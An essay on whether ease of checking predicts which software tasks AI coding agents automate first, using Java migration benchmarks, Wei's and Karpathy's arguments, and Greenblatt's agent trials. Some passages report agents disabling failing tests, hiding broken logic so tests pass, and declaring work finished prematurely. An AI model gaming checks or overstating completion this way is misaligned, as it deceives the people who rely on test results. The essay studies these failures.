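# Verifiability as a predictor of which software work AI agents automate first

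## What it means for software work to be checkable, and what migration can test

Coding agents are AI systems that use a language model to read a program's files, edit them, run commands, and try again based on the results. People have to help them much more with some jobs than with others. Many researchers expect agents to take over software jobs in order of verifiability, which means how easily, quickly and reliably someone can judge a result right or wrong. The AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Jason Wei did much to popularize this idea. Software migration means moving existing software to another language, version, library or platform while keeping its behavior. It looks like a natural place to test the idea because the old program still runs, so anyone can see what the new one should do.

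Programmers write software as text, in a language such as Java. A compiler translates that text into a form a computer can run, and it rejects text that breaks the rules of the language, such as a number where a date belongs. It misses most other errors, so a program that compiles can still charge a customer twice. To catch such errors, programmers write a test suite, a collection of short programs called tests that run pieces of the software on known inputs and compare the outcomes with the right answers. Compilers and test suites are both checkers, automatic procedures that accept or reject a result. Migration adds another checker because it starts from a reference implementation, a working program whose behavior defines what the new one should do. A programmer can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

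An agent can run a checker as often as needed and correct its work between runs, without human supervision. Developers also use checkers in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks many times and a checker supplies the reward.

### Two jobs on one payment service

Suppose an online shop charges cards through a service that runs on Java 8, a version of the language from 2014. The owners want to move the service to Java 17 and also let customers pay in installments.

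For the upgrade, an agent changes the version number in the project's build file and compiles the code. This produces errors because newer Java versions closed off some internal parts that older code relied on, and because some of the libraries (ready-made code that the service uses) no longer work. The agent replaces libraries, rewrites lines and recompiles until no errors remain. It then runs the test suite, which the service's own programmers wrote years ago without the upgrade in mind. For example, one test checks that the books show $25 after a customer pays $40 and gets $15 back. Careful owners would then send a day's recorded payments through both versions and compare the replies. Automated checks can't determine whether all this covers the odd cases the shop depends on, or whether anyone wants to switch over in the week before Christmas.

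*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on migrating 228 public Java projects. A migration succeeded only if the project compiled, passed its original tests unmodified, and lost no more than five percentage points of test coverage, the share of code lines that the tests exercise. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (long since overtaken), got 79.8% of the projects to compile, 63.2% to pass the tests, and 52.3% to pass all three checks. The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on which checks are applied.

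The coverage rule was meant to catch shortcuts. In one project, the agent edited the build file so that two failing tests no longer ran. In another, a central piece of business logic stopped working, but the program caught the error and logged it, so the test passed. Approving a wrong or unusable result is called a false acceptance, and because it can happen, a project can have tests without being verifiable. Many projects also have tests that cover little of their code. May and colleagues could compute coverage for 1,214 of the projects that needed real migration work, and the tests reached half of the code in only 284 of them.

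Before a store can offer installments, someone at the company has to decide who qualifies, what happens after a missed payment, and whether a refund on a half-paid coat reduces the remaining installments or goes back to the card. No compiler can answer these questions. *Agentic AI for Software* (2025), a position paper from software engineering researchers, describes the core difficulty of the whole field as working out what the developer intends.

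Once the company has decided, much of the work resembles the upgrade. The code must compile, and the old tests still show whether ordinary card payments work. But someone has to write tests for the new part. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same wrong guess about refunds in both, and the tests will pass. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) list this among the reasons verifiability is incomplete even in coding, which they consider unusually easy to inspect.

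Usage data show a similar split. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). A model classified the decisions by reading transcripts, so the percentages are rough.

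Both jobs normally end in maintainer review, where the people responsible for a codebase decide whether to merge a change (make it part of the official version). For the upgrade, the reviewer mainly has to check whether anything changed that should not have, while for installments the reviewer also has to judge whether the feature is what the company wanted.

Some migrations are harder than version upgrades. *ScarfBench* (2026) covers 204 tasks of moving Java applications between frameworks, the ready-made code on which programmers build their applications. Many of the five coding agents' results compiled, fewer could start up, and in the best setting 15% passed the behavioral tests. The agents mostly failed even though there was a good way to check their work.

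### A claim about order

The hypothesis is that, other things equal, more verifiable work reaches a given level of autonomy earlier. Autonomy is how much of a task an agent completes without human intervention. The hypothesis predicts the order but not the dates, so installments might follow the Java upgrade by six months or by ten years. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a review of 92 studies of agents in software development, goes further and calls output verifiability the "primary enabler" of adoption.

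"Adoption" runs together things that are worth keeping apart, starting with whether agents can do the work at all. The best-known measure of that is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the evaluation group METR, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted the curve

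$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The fit supplies *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon *h*, the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and later models have had much longer ones. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. Every task in the suite is scored automatically, so time horizons describe checkable work and cannot by themselves show how agents perform without a checker.

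*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, since a developer can have the same agent consult the user constantly or hardly ever. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks. Counting human interventions is a more direct way to measure how much help an agent needs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

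Organizations also decide how much of the work to hand over. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) puts the autonomy an organization allows on its own scale, which an agent's capability informs but does not determine. The owners of the payment service might have an agent that can do the upgrade unaided and still insist on reading every line, because they answer to a bank. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who have good reason to trust their own company's tool, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

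Anthropic argues that agents are permitted to do less than they are capable of. Its usage study compares METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a time horizon of nearly five hours, with the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. The company concedes that the two are not directly comparable. The horizon measures how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the agent's running time, and a fast agent could do five hours of human work in that time. It is somewhat better evidence that the longest stretches grew smoothly across model releases, because they should have jumped with each new model if capability were the only limit.

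The review by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues counts publications, so it doesn't measure any of these outcomes directly. Only 13 of its 92 studies took place in an industrial setting. Five of those 13 were on testing and quality assurance, which fits the hypothesis, and none were on requirements analysis. But none of the 12 studies on coding and implementation, where compilers and tests are common, took place in industry either, while one of the three on design and architecture did. The reviewers attribute the gap in coding to the large, poorly documented codebases of real companies. Thirteen studies are too few to establish an order of automation, and the review left out company reports and blog posts, where industrial use often appears first.

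### What would support the claim, and what would count against it

Suppose two groups of migrations are alike in size and difficulty and differ only in how much of the code their tests exercise. If agents can finish the well-tested group unaided a year before the other, that supports the claim that checkable work is automated first. If agents become able to finish both groups unaided at the same time, that is evidence against it. The claim also gains support if an agent needs less help on a project after the owners have added tests, with the same model and the same kind of task.

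The claim would also be less useful if agents could write routine reports unaided, which no machine can check, before they could handle well-tested programming jobs that call for new ideas. The careful version, which applies only when other things are equal, would still hold because only the programming jobs call for new ideas, but it would be of little use to a forecaster. The low scores on *ScarfBench* do not refute the claim either, because a job can be easy to check and hard to do. But "other things equal" can be used to explain away any contrary result unless the forecaster names the other things beforehand.

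*FreshBrew* cannot compare well-tested projects with poorly tested ones, because it kept only projects whose tests reach at least half of the code, so that its scores could be trusted. Among those projects, success fell as the number of tests rose. It also fell with lines of code and the number of libraries, so the most likely explanation is that projects with more tests are bigger, not that tests reduce success.

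### Why success at migration is hard to interpret

Migrations are easy to check, but they are also repetitive, well specified and highly decomposable, meaning they split into small steps that workers can complete without knowing much about the whole task. If agents do well at migrations, any of these properties could be the reason, which is the main difficulty in using migration to test whether verifiability predicts automation.

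In interviews that accompanied the staff survey, Anthropic's engineers said they hand Claude work that is easy to verify, but they also named work that is well defined or self-contained, work where quality matters little, and work that bores them. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) hypothesizes that efficiency gains are greatest where automated verification is possible, and that trustworthy systems emerge first where the task is well delimited. A Java upgrade meets both conditions, so it can't separate their effects.

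*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes older automation, which required someone to spell out the task, from agents, which require only that someone can verify the result. OpenRewrite, a tool that applies migration rules written in advance by experts, is automation of the older sort. In the tests by May and colleagues, it got 54.4% of the projects to compile but only 7.0% to pass their tests, far below the best agent. The comparison favors the agents, since OpenRewrite is meant to save programmers time and not to work alone, and it could not process 69 of the 228 projects. Even so, the result suggests that being repetitive was not enough to make the work automatable. Errors that no rule anticipated still had to be fixed, and the agents had compiler and test output to work from. They also had a language model's general knowledge of Java, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely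 to the checks.

A toy model shows how completely the causes can mask each other. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, describes a task as a series of decisions. A share *ν* of them is novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, and *v* is the degree to which a machine can check the output, from 0 to 1. In one of his simulations human effort per decision is

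$$\frac{H}{E} = \nu\,(1 - 0.8v) + 0.05\,(1 - v) + 0.02$$

The formula gives an effort of 0.17 for a routine task that no machine can check (*ν* = 0.1, *v* = 0) and 0.18 for a highly novel task with perfect checks (*ν* = 0.8, *v* = 1), so nobody could tell the two apart from how much help the agent needed. A routine task with perfect checks, which is roughly where the Java upgrade belongs, comes to 0.04. Liang chose the coefficients himself, so these figures are not evidence about real agents. He keeps the two terms separate because a checker can reject a wrong answer without supplying the right one, and that reasoning is sound.

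In a migration, the old program supplies all or most of the specification. The agent can read the program to learn what to build, and the checker can use it to decide what to accept. An experimenter can partly separate these two roles by letting the agent read the old code while withholding the tests and any chance to compare outputs, or by giving the same agent well-tested and poorly tested projects of similar size.

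## The view that automatic checks decide what is automated first

The usual argument for this view is about training. If a checker can score attempts at a task, a model can practice it an enormous number of times. Otherwise, the developer has to hope that practice on other tasks carries over. A second argument is that an agent can correct its own work between runs of a checker. People tend to conflate the two arguments, though they lead to different expectations about migration.

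### Wei's "verifier's law"

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, July 2025) begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, yet Wei says any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. This is true only of the parts a visitor can see, since a layperson would not notice that the site stores passwords carelessly. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, means adding them again. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it takes years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

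People can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. A teacher with an answer key can mark a hard mathematics problem at a glance, and a programmer with a thorough set of tests can judge code without reading it.

From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law. The ease of training an AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is," and AI will solve everything that is "possible to solve and easy to verify." He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

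1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

The Java upgrade of the payment service meets most of the conditions on this list. The owners can settle most disputes about what counts as correct by checking the old version, and they can test as many copies at once as they will pay for. The share of tests that pass gives a rough ranking. A large test suite can take minutes or hours to run, not "a few seconds". The upgrade may not meet the fourth condition, because an agent can get tests to pass by switching them off. The installments feature fails the first condition until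 someone at the company decides what happens to the refund on the half-paid coat.

Wei's main evidence is the history of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks were easy to check, and AI has so far solved most of them. But he also points out that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, so it doesn't show how AI would have done on them. It is good evidence that AI tends to solve checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence that AI solves them sooner than other tasks, which a claim about the order of automation requires.

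"Law" is also too strong a word. Wei gives no units for measuring either of the quantities he calls proportional, and because the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", a defender can excuse any failure by saying that the task wasn't possible, or wasn't possible yet. He does believe, though, that any solvable problem that meets all five conditions will be solved within the next few years.

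Wei's favorite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Wei describes the method as a clever kind of guess-and-check. He adds that it optimizes for a single problem, which would be a flaw in ordinary machine learning, where a model is supposed to do well on problems it hasn't seen. It isn't a flaw here because people only want the one solution. The owners of the payment service also need just one upgrade and don't care whether the agent could repeat it elsewhere.

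AlphaEvolve fits Wei's law less well than he suggests, because the law is about training and AlphaEvolve's search improves the candidate programs, not the language model that proposes them. The example supports the argument about checking during the work.

### Specifying and verifying

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) argues that a forecaster in the 1980s should have predicted which jobs computers would change by asking whether someone could specify the work, meaning write down a fixed procedure for it in advance. Typing, bookkeeping and calculating by hand all qualified. With neural networks, he argues, nobody has to write the procedure. A developer states an objective, and training searches for a network that does well on it. He concludes that a forecaster should now ask whether anyone can tell good results from bad ones, because this new kind of software "easily automates what you can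 verify."

The Java upgrade contains both kinds of work. Rules like OpenRewrite's handle the changes an expert can specify in advance, and the compiler and tests reveal many of the errors that no rule covers.

Karpathy says a model can practice a task only if its environment (the setting in which the model acts and receives a score) is resettable, efficient and rewardable. This means the model can start a new attempt, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. Resetting is the main addition to Wei's list. A developer can restore a fresh copy of a software project in seconds, but sending a customer a wrong bill can't be fully undone, because the customer will remember it.

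Unlike Wei, Karpathy does not ask for low noise, and this seems like a real omission. A model trained against a poor checker gets better at satisfying the checker, but not necessarily at the task. One of Karpathy's examples of a verifiable objective is the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure that accurately, but an hour of watching may have been worth nothing to the viewer.

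Verifiable claims can also be hard to check. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, ran a commentary on Karpathy's essay that discusses an AI-generated biography of the software developer Tim Bray. When Bray read it, he found many subtle errors that nobody else would have caught. The facts of his life are verifiable in the sense that each claim about them is true or false, but a developer who wanted to use them in training would have to keep asking Bray.

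### Checks in training

Suppose a developer collects thousands of public projects written for Java 8. The model receives a copy of one project and tries, say, sixteen times to upgrade it. A checker compiles each result, runs the tests, and awards a point to every attempt that passes. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts, and the process repeats with the next project. No person has to review the attempts. To train a model on features like installments in the same way, the developer would have to pay people to grade the attempts, and they might well disagree.

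Automatic checks also help developers choose between ways of training a model, as AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; SWE stands for software engineering). Developers make this choice constantly, and if they can score a task automatically, they can compare the resulting models on it and keep the method that did best. The task then shapes the model even if no model was ever trained on it directly.

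Models have to improve in other ways at work that nobody can score. Karpathy lists imitation of human examples, which he considers weaker, and generalization from other tasks, which he qualifies with "fingers crossed." Greenblatt thinks that judgment, by which he means making sensible decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, doesn't carry over well from one field to another. In fields where developers don't do much reinforcement learning, judgment would then improve mainly through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. He guesses that progress in pretraining is two or three times slower than AI progress overall. If he's right, the gap between AI performance on checkable and uncheckable work should widen for as long as reinforcement learning keeps producing gains.

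Karpathy has since qualified his view. In the interview that he published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he explains the unevenness of AI by whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. Models improved a lot at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he attributes much of this to the large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI added to the training material. He believes that many other tasks would be just as easy to score but were left out of training because companies saw less money in them. In his experience, the code that agents write often works but is bloated and brittle, and he suspects that this is because training includes no reward for elegance, or no good one.

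This version is more plausible than the original claim, but it makes the original harder to test. Programming is both easy to check and extremely valuable to AI companies, which do a great deal of it themselves. If agents master Java upgrades early, the reason could be the automatic checks or the companies' money and attention. A cleaner test would be a checkable task that the large companies have ignored. Karpathy expects that a smaller firm could build its own practice environment for such a task and train a model to do it well. If several firms tried this and failed, that would be strong evidence against his view.

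A task's suitability for training also depends on the model. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post from 2026, describes a test in which twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an experiment from an AI safety paper. In the experiment, two players take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. One player argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and a judge who sees only six pixels picks the winner. Each model made three attempts, and the post's author counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met.

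Almost no attempt before GPT-5 was fully correct, while all three of GPT-5.6's attempts were. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The author argues that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuited to training with automatic rewards, because the attempts were so bad that a checker could hardly have told them apart. The evidence is one task and a small number of attempts, but the reasoning is sound for training, because an algorithm learns nothing from a checker that fails every attempt, even if the checker is right each time. Some work that seems uncheckable today may only be work that models still do very badly.

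### Checks while the agent works

Greenblatt says he had underestimated the second mechanism. In the loop he describes, an agent first writes a test suite or other measurements. It then spends a huge amount of effort changing its solution, rerunning the tests and fixing what fails. This works best when good tests are easy to write and run, the results show clearly what needs fixing, and small fixes add up to a solution. Agents still get confused and make bad decisions, but few of these mistakes are fatal if a test exposes them. Since the tests can be wrong too, he suggests having several AIs write them or having the agent improve them over time. In a migration, the agent may be able to skip much of the test writing because the old tests and program already exist.

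The crudest version of this loop is to start over after every failure. Suppose an agent has probability *p* of finishing a job correctly on any one attempt, and a perfect checker, which approves correct results and nothing else. (Real checkers are not perfect.) The probability that *k* attempts in a row all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

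$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the agent succeeds about 89% of the time. With twenty attempts, it succeeds about 99% of the time. Without a checker, someone with ten results could only pick one at random and would get a correct one 20% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

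The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a failed first try does not change the odds of the second, and that *p* is the same for every job. Neither assumption is likely to hold for real agents. Greenblatt notes that when an AI succeeds on half of a set of tasks, this is mostly because some tasks are harder for it than others, and only slightly because it fails at random.

Retries can help much less when an agent's chance of success varies from job to job. If an agent starts from scratch on each attempt and has a 20% chance on every job, ten attempts per job get it through about 89% of the jobs. If it has a 40% chance on half of the jobs and no chance on the other half, its average success rate on a single attempt is still 20%, but ten attempts per job get it through only about 50%. If it always succeeds on one job in five and never on the others, retrying gains nothing. For an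 agent that starts from scratch each time and averages 20% on a single attempt, 89% is therefore the best case.

An agent that reads the error messages can beat that figure, because it keeps what worked and changes what didn't. Correcting mistakes this way matters most on long jobs. If an upgrade takes 50 steps and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8%. If a checker catches every mistake as it happens and the agent gets one more try at that step, its chance of getting each step right rises to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing the whole job correctly rises to about 88%.

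These numbers are invented and rely on the same independence assumption. The example also applies only to jobs that divide into steps a checker can judge separately, which not all checkable work does. But it illustrates how a modest ability to recover from errors can turn an agent that nearly always fails at long jobs into one that usually succeeds. Greenblatt takes this reasoning to its limit, where an agent that is general enough and keeps noticing and recovering from its mistakes could work on a task of any length.

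Each attempt costs money because it uses computing time. Greenblatt's estimates of what agents can do assume that an agent may spend about as much on a job as a person would cost. Expensive tests use up that budget in fewer attempts. An AI company can test whether a change to its training software harms the finished model by training the model again, but it can't afford to do that ten times to correct an agent's mistakes.

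The second mechanism relates more directly to autonomy than the first, because even a capable agent may need a person to point out its mistakes, and in well-tested code the test suite can catch many of them.

### Tasks an agent can check for itself

Greenblatt uses the two mechanisms to put tasks in an order:

1. software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, so that the agent can check its own work as it goes;
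2. tasks that developers can readily check in training or evaluation, but that the agent cannot easily check for itself;
3. tasks that are harder to check.

An upgrade with a good test suite belongs at the top level. The second level is less familiar. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim makes a similar distinction between a coding task that comes with its own tests and a competition mathematics problem for which the developer holds the answer. The developer can use that answer to reward correct solutions during training, but the model has no answer key when it later works on a new problem. A decision about the shop's installment terms would belong at the third level, because nobody can say quickly whether it was a good one.

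Greenblatt's impression is that the gap in performance between the first level and the second is much larger than the gap between the second and the third. The two mechanisms could explain this. Tasks at the first level benefit from checks both in training and while the agent is working, while tasks at the second level benefit only in training. If the first gap is larger, being able to keep correcting the work must help more than being able to train on it, and the training argument, on which Wei and Karpathy built their case, would account for the smaller part of the effect.

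Greenblatt doesn't measure these gaps, but he estimates that time horizons on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas are around 20 times longer than on the tasks METR uses. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, so a developer's ability to score the work can't explain the difference. But the two groups of tasks differ in more than what the agent can check for itself. For example, Greenblatt mentions how well the work lends itself to small repeated improvements.

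The ordering of the two mechanisms matters for migration because training improves a model at a kind of task, while correction at work depends on the particular project. A model that has practiced on thousands of well-tested Java projects may have learned enough about Java upgrades to upgrade a project that has no tests, even though it would get little correction there. If training matters more, agents should do about equally well on tested and untested projects, and the relevant question is how checkable Java upgrades are in general. If correction at work matters more, the same agent should do much better on projects with good tests.

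Taking the tests away from an agent does not separate the two effects perfectly. An agent that practiced with tests has probably learned to rely on them, so it might do worse without them than an agent that had learned to work that way. The experiment would then exaggerate how much correcting mistakes during a task contributes.

### Greenblatt's trials

Greenblatt tested his view on two software projects that he thinks would take people 3 to 30 person-years. Both were easy and cheap to check. He used the models of early 2026 and his own program for coordinating many agents. Before starting, he spent one to two hours writing instructions about what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on. He reused much of the text for other tasks.

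Greenblatt estimates that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program matched or came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects, but it fell short in others and had bugs and missing features. The other project seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its type. Code quality was low in both projects, though Greenblatt says he has since found methods that would have made it mostly acceptable.

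The agents did only part of the work he thinks the projects require, somewhere between less than 1% (three months out of thirty years) and a third (twelve months out of three years). They also needed some supervision. They tended to declare themselves finished before trying the harder improvements, and he had to remind them of their priorities, urge them to continue and tell them to clean up their code, although his instructions already covered that. He expects that fifteen minutes of human advice per day of running time would have helped a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project. Still, the agents did months' worth of useful work with a few hours of human attention, which is a great deal of autonomy by earlier standards.

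Greenblatt does not reveal what the two projects were, so outsiders can't judge whether 3 to 30 person-years is a fair estimate, how good the tests were, or whether the models had seen similar programs in training. He reports that several runs with different prompts and settings gave much the same results, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but his estimates of useful work are still one expert's opinion of his own system.

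The trials also lack a comparison with an equally large project that had poor checks. He did use the same setup to automate parts of his own safety research, where checking is harder, and got pieces of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. But those research projects were small, so they couldn't have yielded a year's worth of work however well the agents did.

Another of his trials fits the view less well. He gave the agents an AI research problem that was easy and cheap to check, and asked them to improve on something people had already optimized heavily. They made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Liang's point about checkers applies here, since the agents could use theirs to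 reject an adjustment but not to find a better one.

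## The view that small steps, a working original and little need for new ideas explain more

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that as of March 2026 the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas was between a month and several years. A commenter replied that such projects may be shorter than they look, because a job that would take one programmer a year can consist of hundreds of small repairs. If strangers could make those repairs one after another without understanding the whole project, an agent needs only enough skill to make one repair at a time. This reply is the core of a rival view that agents do well at migrations mainly because the work splits into small steps, most questions can be answered by checking a working original, and few steps need a new idea.

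### A relay of strangers

METR (2026) points out that a time horizon measures serial human labor. One person's hours build on each other, so a programmer still knows on Thursday what she learned on Monday. The commenter proposed a different question for agents that can use unlimited computing time. If an unlimited number of people were available, but each could work on the project for only *T* hours, how large would *T* have to be for them to finish? A year-long project that people could finish in two-day stints would then count as a two-day project.

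Reimplementing a program that comes with a test suite suits such a relay. A newcomer picks one failing test, checks what the original program does, writes that piece, and reruns the other tests to make sure nothing else broke. In the payment service, someone could fix the rounding of partial refunds this way without learning how the shop handles stolen cards. The commenter thought it plausible that people with a few days each could finish a whole project of this kind, and guessed that the relevant horizon was a few days or a week. The search for security holes also divides well, since many people can look in different places and then follow up the best leads.

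The commenter cites how AI reimplementations fail as evidence. A huge team of strangers would make many mistakes in whatever the tests don't cover, and their code would be hard to maintain. Agents' work has roughly the same faults, as did Greenblatt's two large projects. But training against tests would also produce these faults, because the reward doesn't depend on anything the tests leave out. Nobody in the exchange measured how much each cause contributes.

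Another commenter imagines firing the programmer halfway through a long job and hiring a capable stranger. The stranger can carry on if nearly everything she needs is public knowledge or can be learned quickly from the notes, but she gets stuck if the work depends on years of decisions that nobody wrote down. This would help explain why agents struggle in the large, poorly documented codebases of real companies, even where tests exist.

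### What Greenblatt accepted

Greenblatt agreed that the horizon was probably only a few days by the relay measure, and that this measure may describe AI capabilities better than the usual one. His program for coordinating agents mostly splits up tasks, and he said something like this was necessary for good performance.

He objected to the unlimited budget because an unlimited supply of strangers might eventually finish almost anything, whereas his estimates were for agents that cost between 1% and 100% as much as people. Under the stricter version he suggested, an AI has a one-week relay horizon if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each leave after a week and whose total hours are at most about 100 times what the job normally takes.

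The limit matters because every handover takes time. If each newcomer needs *r* hours to get oriented, a relay with stints of *T* hours needs *T*/(*T* − *r*) times the usual labor. One day of reading in a five-day stint increases the labor by only a quarter. Seven hours of reading in an eight-hour stint multiplies it by eight, and if the reading takes longer than the stint, the relay never finishes. Agents may have an advantage, since Greenblatt thinks they already absorb a project's state much faster than people do, provided someone has written it down clearly. If so, a relay of agents could do more than a relay of people would suggest.

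The commenter accepted the point about budgets but said the slowdown for these tasks might be small even with short stints. By then they disagreed mostly about quantities. Greenblatt added that a relay horizon of a week would matter far more than an ordinary horizon of a week, because it could speed up AI research considerably. The commenter agreed, but expected agents of this kind to be weaker at learning on the job and to need close human involvement for longer. This matters for autonomy, because an agent that can finish a lot of divisible work may still need a person to divide up the rest.

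A reader of Redwood Research's blog took the idea further, suggesting that past some time horizon, a coordinating program should be able to split a project of any length into pieces that agents can handle. The reader weakly guessed that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks. This assumes that somebody can split the project, which may require understanding all of it. It is also hard to tell when a model has passed eight hours. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

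### Five hundred steps

Suppose the Java upgrade takes 500 edits and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Suppose also that errors are independent and that a single wrong edit ruins the result. Without checks, the chance of a correct upgrade is 0.99 to the 500th power, or about 0.7%. Dividing the job into 500 pieces doesn't help by itself, because every piece still has to be right.

With a perfect checker that tests only the finished upgrade, the owners could throw away failures and start over, but they would need about 152 full attempts on average to get one success. If the checker instead tests every edit and the agent can retry each failed edit once, the agent's chance of getting each edit right rises to 99.99%, and its chance of getting all 500 right rises to about 95%.

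The checks don't have to be this close together. If a job has *s* steps, the agent gets each right with probability *p*, and it redoes each stretch of *m* steps until the stretch passes, the average number of steps it performs is

$$N = \frac{s}{p^m}$$

For the 500 edits this gives:

| Edits between checks | Average attempts per stretch | Average edits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 505 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 553 |
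| 50 | 1.65 | 826 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 1,366 |
| 500 | 152 | about 76,000 |

Checking every fifty edits gets most of the benefit. The jobs in the first and last rows are equally verifiable if the only test is whether a machine can judge the finished product, yet one takes about 150 times as much work as the other. Real agents do better than the last row when a failed test points to the fault, which requires a program with parts that can be tested separately.

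If no machine can check the work, a person has to. Liang calculates how many steps an agent can take before its chance of having made no mistake drops below a chosen level. With 99% reliability per step and a level of 80%, the agent can take 22 steps, so a person would have to inspect the 500 edits about 23 times. At 95% reliability, it can take four steps, which means 125 inspections. Automatic checks can replace these inspections.

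Splitting a job into small steps can also make it possible to check work that had no check before. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading language models working alone had failed beyond five or six disks. The researchers used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to fresh agents that saw only what they needed for that move, and accepted an answer once it had *k* more votes than any other. They also discarded answers with signs of error, such as a broken format, because an agent that gets the format wrong has often reasoned badly too. The system completed all the moves without an error, using relatively small models.

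In the worst case, where all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If each agent is right 99% of the time and the winning answer needs a lead of two votes, that answer is right 99.99% of the time. All 500 edits would then succeed about 95% of the time, the same as with a perfect checker and one retry. This takes slightly more than two agents per edit on average. It is the best argument for putting decomposability first, because agreement among agents can replace a checker once the steps are small enough.

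Voting on each step has limits. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given, but an agent doing an upgrade doesn't start with a list of the 500 edits needed. Their method also requires that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. *LEAD* (2026) reports that voting on single steps fails on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where some moves are much more error-prone than others. For example, if an agent has only a 30% chance of getting a difficult edit right and the wrong answers agree, a vote that stops when one answer leads by two picks the right answer only 16% of the time, which is worse than asking a single agent. With a perfect checker, ten independent tries would get the edit right 97% of the time. Agreement can therefore replace a checker on easy steps, but an outside check is much more useful on hard ones. The remedy in *LEAD* is to let agents look several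 moves ahead, which partly undoes the division into steps.

### Hard parts and new ideas

Greenblatt treats the need for ideas as separate from ease of checking. The more a job depends on clever ideas, the less an agent can achieve through small repeated improvements. Much software work consists of many different tedious tasks, which an agent can keep working through.

Another exchange under his post suggests that a few hard parts can matter more than the number of steps. If jobs were strings of equally risky, independent steps, the length at which an agent succeeds half the time would be about 6.6 times the length at which it succeeds 90% of the time (log 0.5 divided by log 0.9). Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026 has a far wider gap: years to decades at 50% and hours or days at 90%. Even a working year is about 50 times as long as a working week. The commenter who did this calculation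 proposed that some jobs contain a trap, a part that needs an idea or good taste, and that longer jobs are only slightly more likely to contain one. Greenblatt agreed that some of the jobs have a part that is hard for AIs. But the wide gap is his guess, so it doesn't establish that the traps exist.

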